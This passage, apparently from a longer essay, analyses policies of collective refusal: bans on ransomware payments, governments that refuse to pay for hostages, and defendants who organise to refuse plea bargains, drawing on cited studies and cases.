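### Promises and bans

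In late 2023, more than 40 countries in the US-led International Counter Ransomware Initiative pledged that institutions under their national governments would not pay ransoms. The pledge left out private companies and the regional and local authorities that national governments don't control. In Sophos's survey, 72% of state and local government organizations with locked data paid the ransom, the highest share of any sector.

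North Carolina and Florida forbid state agencies and local governments to pay ransoms. In July 2025, the UK government announced plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and by operators of critical infrastructure, including hospitals, schools and local councils. Other businesses would have to tell the government before paying. The plan still needed legislation.

A ban of this kind would hardly affect criminals who attack at random. If 70% of victims already refuse to pay, and a ban covers a fifth of all victims and makes every one of them refuse, the share rises only to 76%. The ban could do more against criminals who choose their victims, because they can tell which organizations are hospitals or councils. Those criminals might leave public bodies alone and attack private companies instead. They might also attack a few hospitals to test whether the government will really let a hospital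 go without its records.

Dey and Lahiri's model gives a reason to do almost the opposite of the UK plan. Firms that would suffer extreme losses by refusing may do less harm by paying, so Dey and Lahiri suggest a partial ban that exempts such firms, which could well include hospitals and power companies. But an exemption would also show criminals whom to attack. The UK plan makes more sense if the government is ready to help the organizations it bans from paying.

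Companies can also evade a ban by paying in secret. Nieuwesteeg and Faure note that companies often pay ransoms secretly, and that a ban gives them a reason to hide the whole attack, which leaves other companies less prepared for the next one. They consider a milder alternative, a tax on ransoms, which would let desperate victims pay. Companies could evade the tax by hiding their payments too. Subsidizing victims who refuse to pay avoids this problem, since they have to report the attack to get the money.

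### Governments that refuse to pay for hostages

Researchers have also tested whether government concessions lead to more kidnappings. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016), in *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the estimated increase was 26% to 57%.

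*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, 2017) examined Western hostages since 2001. Citizens of countries that paid ransoms did not seem to be at greater risk of kidnapping than citizens of countries that refused, but they were much more likely to survive it. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union and only 25% of those from the United States.

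Both studies may be right. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they can reach and learn their nationality afterwards, ransoms from some countries encourage the kidnapping of foreigners from every country. A country that refuses to pay is then like an adopter whom the threatener can't identify. Its citizens suffer more when they are kidnapped, and other countries' payments keep kidnapping profitable. Killing an American hostage may also frighten other governments into paying.

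Governments have tried to solve this by refusing together. In June 2013 the leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, rejected ransom payments to terrorists. A year later, the *New York Times* reported that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had collected at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008, mostly from European governments, which denied paying. Outsiders could not check who was keeping the promise, so a government could pay in secret and keep its reputation for refusing.

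Secrecy also weakens the studies, because researchers can classify countries only by the concessions that become known. If some "refusing" countries secretly pay, comparing them with countries known to make concessions will understate the effect of refusal.

Some countries have instead tried to stop families from paying. Italy passed a law in 1991 under which the authorities freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's relatives. Kidnappings for ransom became rare in the following years, but they had already fallen far from their peak of about 75 in 1977, and the police had become better at catching kidnappers. Families also had a new reason not to report a kidnapping, since they would lose access to their money, so some of the decline in the official figures may reflect unreported kidnappings.

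Colombia made it a crime to pay ransoms in 1993, but its Constitutional Court struck down the penalties for families within the year. Kidnappings rose to more than 3,000 in 2000. The rise is weak evidence about the effect of bans, because families were free to pay for nearly all of that time.

In these cases researchers know roughly how many people kidnappers took and how many came home. They mostly have to guess what share of demands the targets refused, and they know even less about how much kidnappers lost by holding or killing a hostage. They therefore cannot tell how close any group of countries came to the threshold.

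### Defendants who refuse to plead guilty

Armstrong's example of plea bargaining has a large literature. In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar (2009) argue that a prosecutor with the resources for only a few trials can credibly threaten many defendants with trial because the defendants can't coordinate. If all of them refused to plead guilty, the prosecutor would have to drop many cases or offer much better terms.

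Suppose a prosecutor has 100 defendants and can try only ten. Anyone who goes to trial gets ten years, and the prosecutor offers two years for a guilty plea. If more than ten defendants refuse, the prosecutor picks ten of them at random and drops the other cases.

| Defendants who refuse | Chance of a trial for each | Average sentence for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 years |
| 25 | 40% | 4 years |
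| 50 | 20% | 2 years |
| 100 | 10% | 1 year |

When more than 50 defendants refuse to plead guilty, refusing is better than pleading guilty. As with Kalai and Kalai's rebels, each new refuser makes the others safer.

But the prosecutor doesn't have to choose at random. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar stress that a prosecutor can set defendants' interests against one another by timing and targeting offers. In this example, the prosecutor could announce an order for the trials, like the list that Johnson's punishers work down. The defendants would then plead guilty ten at a time, until all 100 had done so without a trial.

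The prosecutor could also offer 50 of the defendants 11 months each, slightly less than the year they would expect if everyone refused. If they accept, the average sentence for the other 50 rises to two years, and those 50 no longer have a reason to refuse. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar conclude that plea bargaining may leave defendants worse off as a group, even though each of them chooses to accept.

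In *No Justice, No Pleas* (2022), law professor Andrew Crespo proposes that defendants form plea bargaining unions, which would organize them to plead not guilty together and overload the courts. Crespo acknowledges that the state might strike back. It could, for example, find money for more trials or ask for harsher sentences. Even if it didn't, many defendants are in jail awaiting trial and can go home sooner by pleading guilty. A defence lawyer also has to advise each client on that client's own interests, even when the group would do better if the client refused to plead guilty.

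Defendants did form something like a union after police in Washington arrested more than 200 people during protests at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most of those arrested faced felony charges. Many signed a statement of unity promising not to make deals that would harm the others, and only about 20 pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted the first six to stand trial. Prosecutors dropped the charges against 129 people in January 2018 and against the rest that July.

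The refusal held, and the defendants avoided the long sentences that prosecutors had threatened. But the cases were also weak. Prosecutors had little evidence about what most individuals had done, and a judge found that they had withheld video from the defence, so the charges might have collapsed even if far more defendants had pleaded guilty.

About nine in ten defendants refused, a share that is better documented than in the other cases. The threshold remains unknown because we don't know how many trials the prosecutors could have managed. These defendants had advantages that most defendants lack. They knew they were all in the same case, they shared a cause, and most were free while they waited for trial. A union of strangers arrested on different days for different offences would have to recruit its members one at a time, while the prosecutor was already making them offers.
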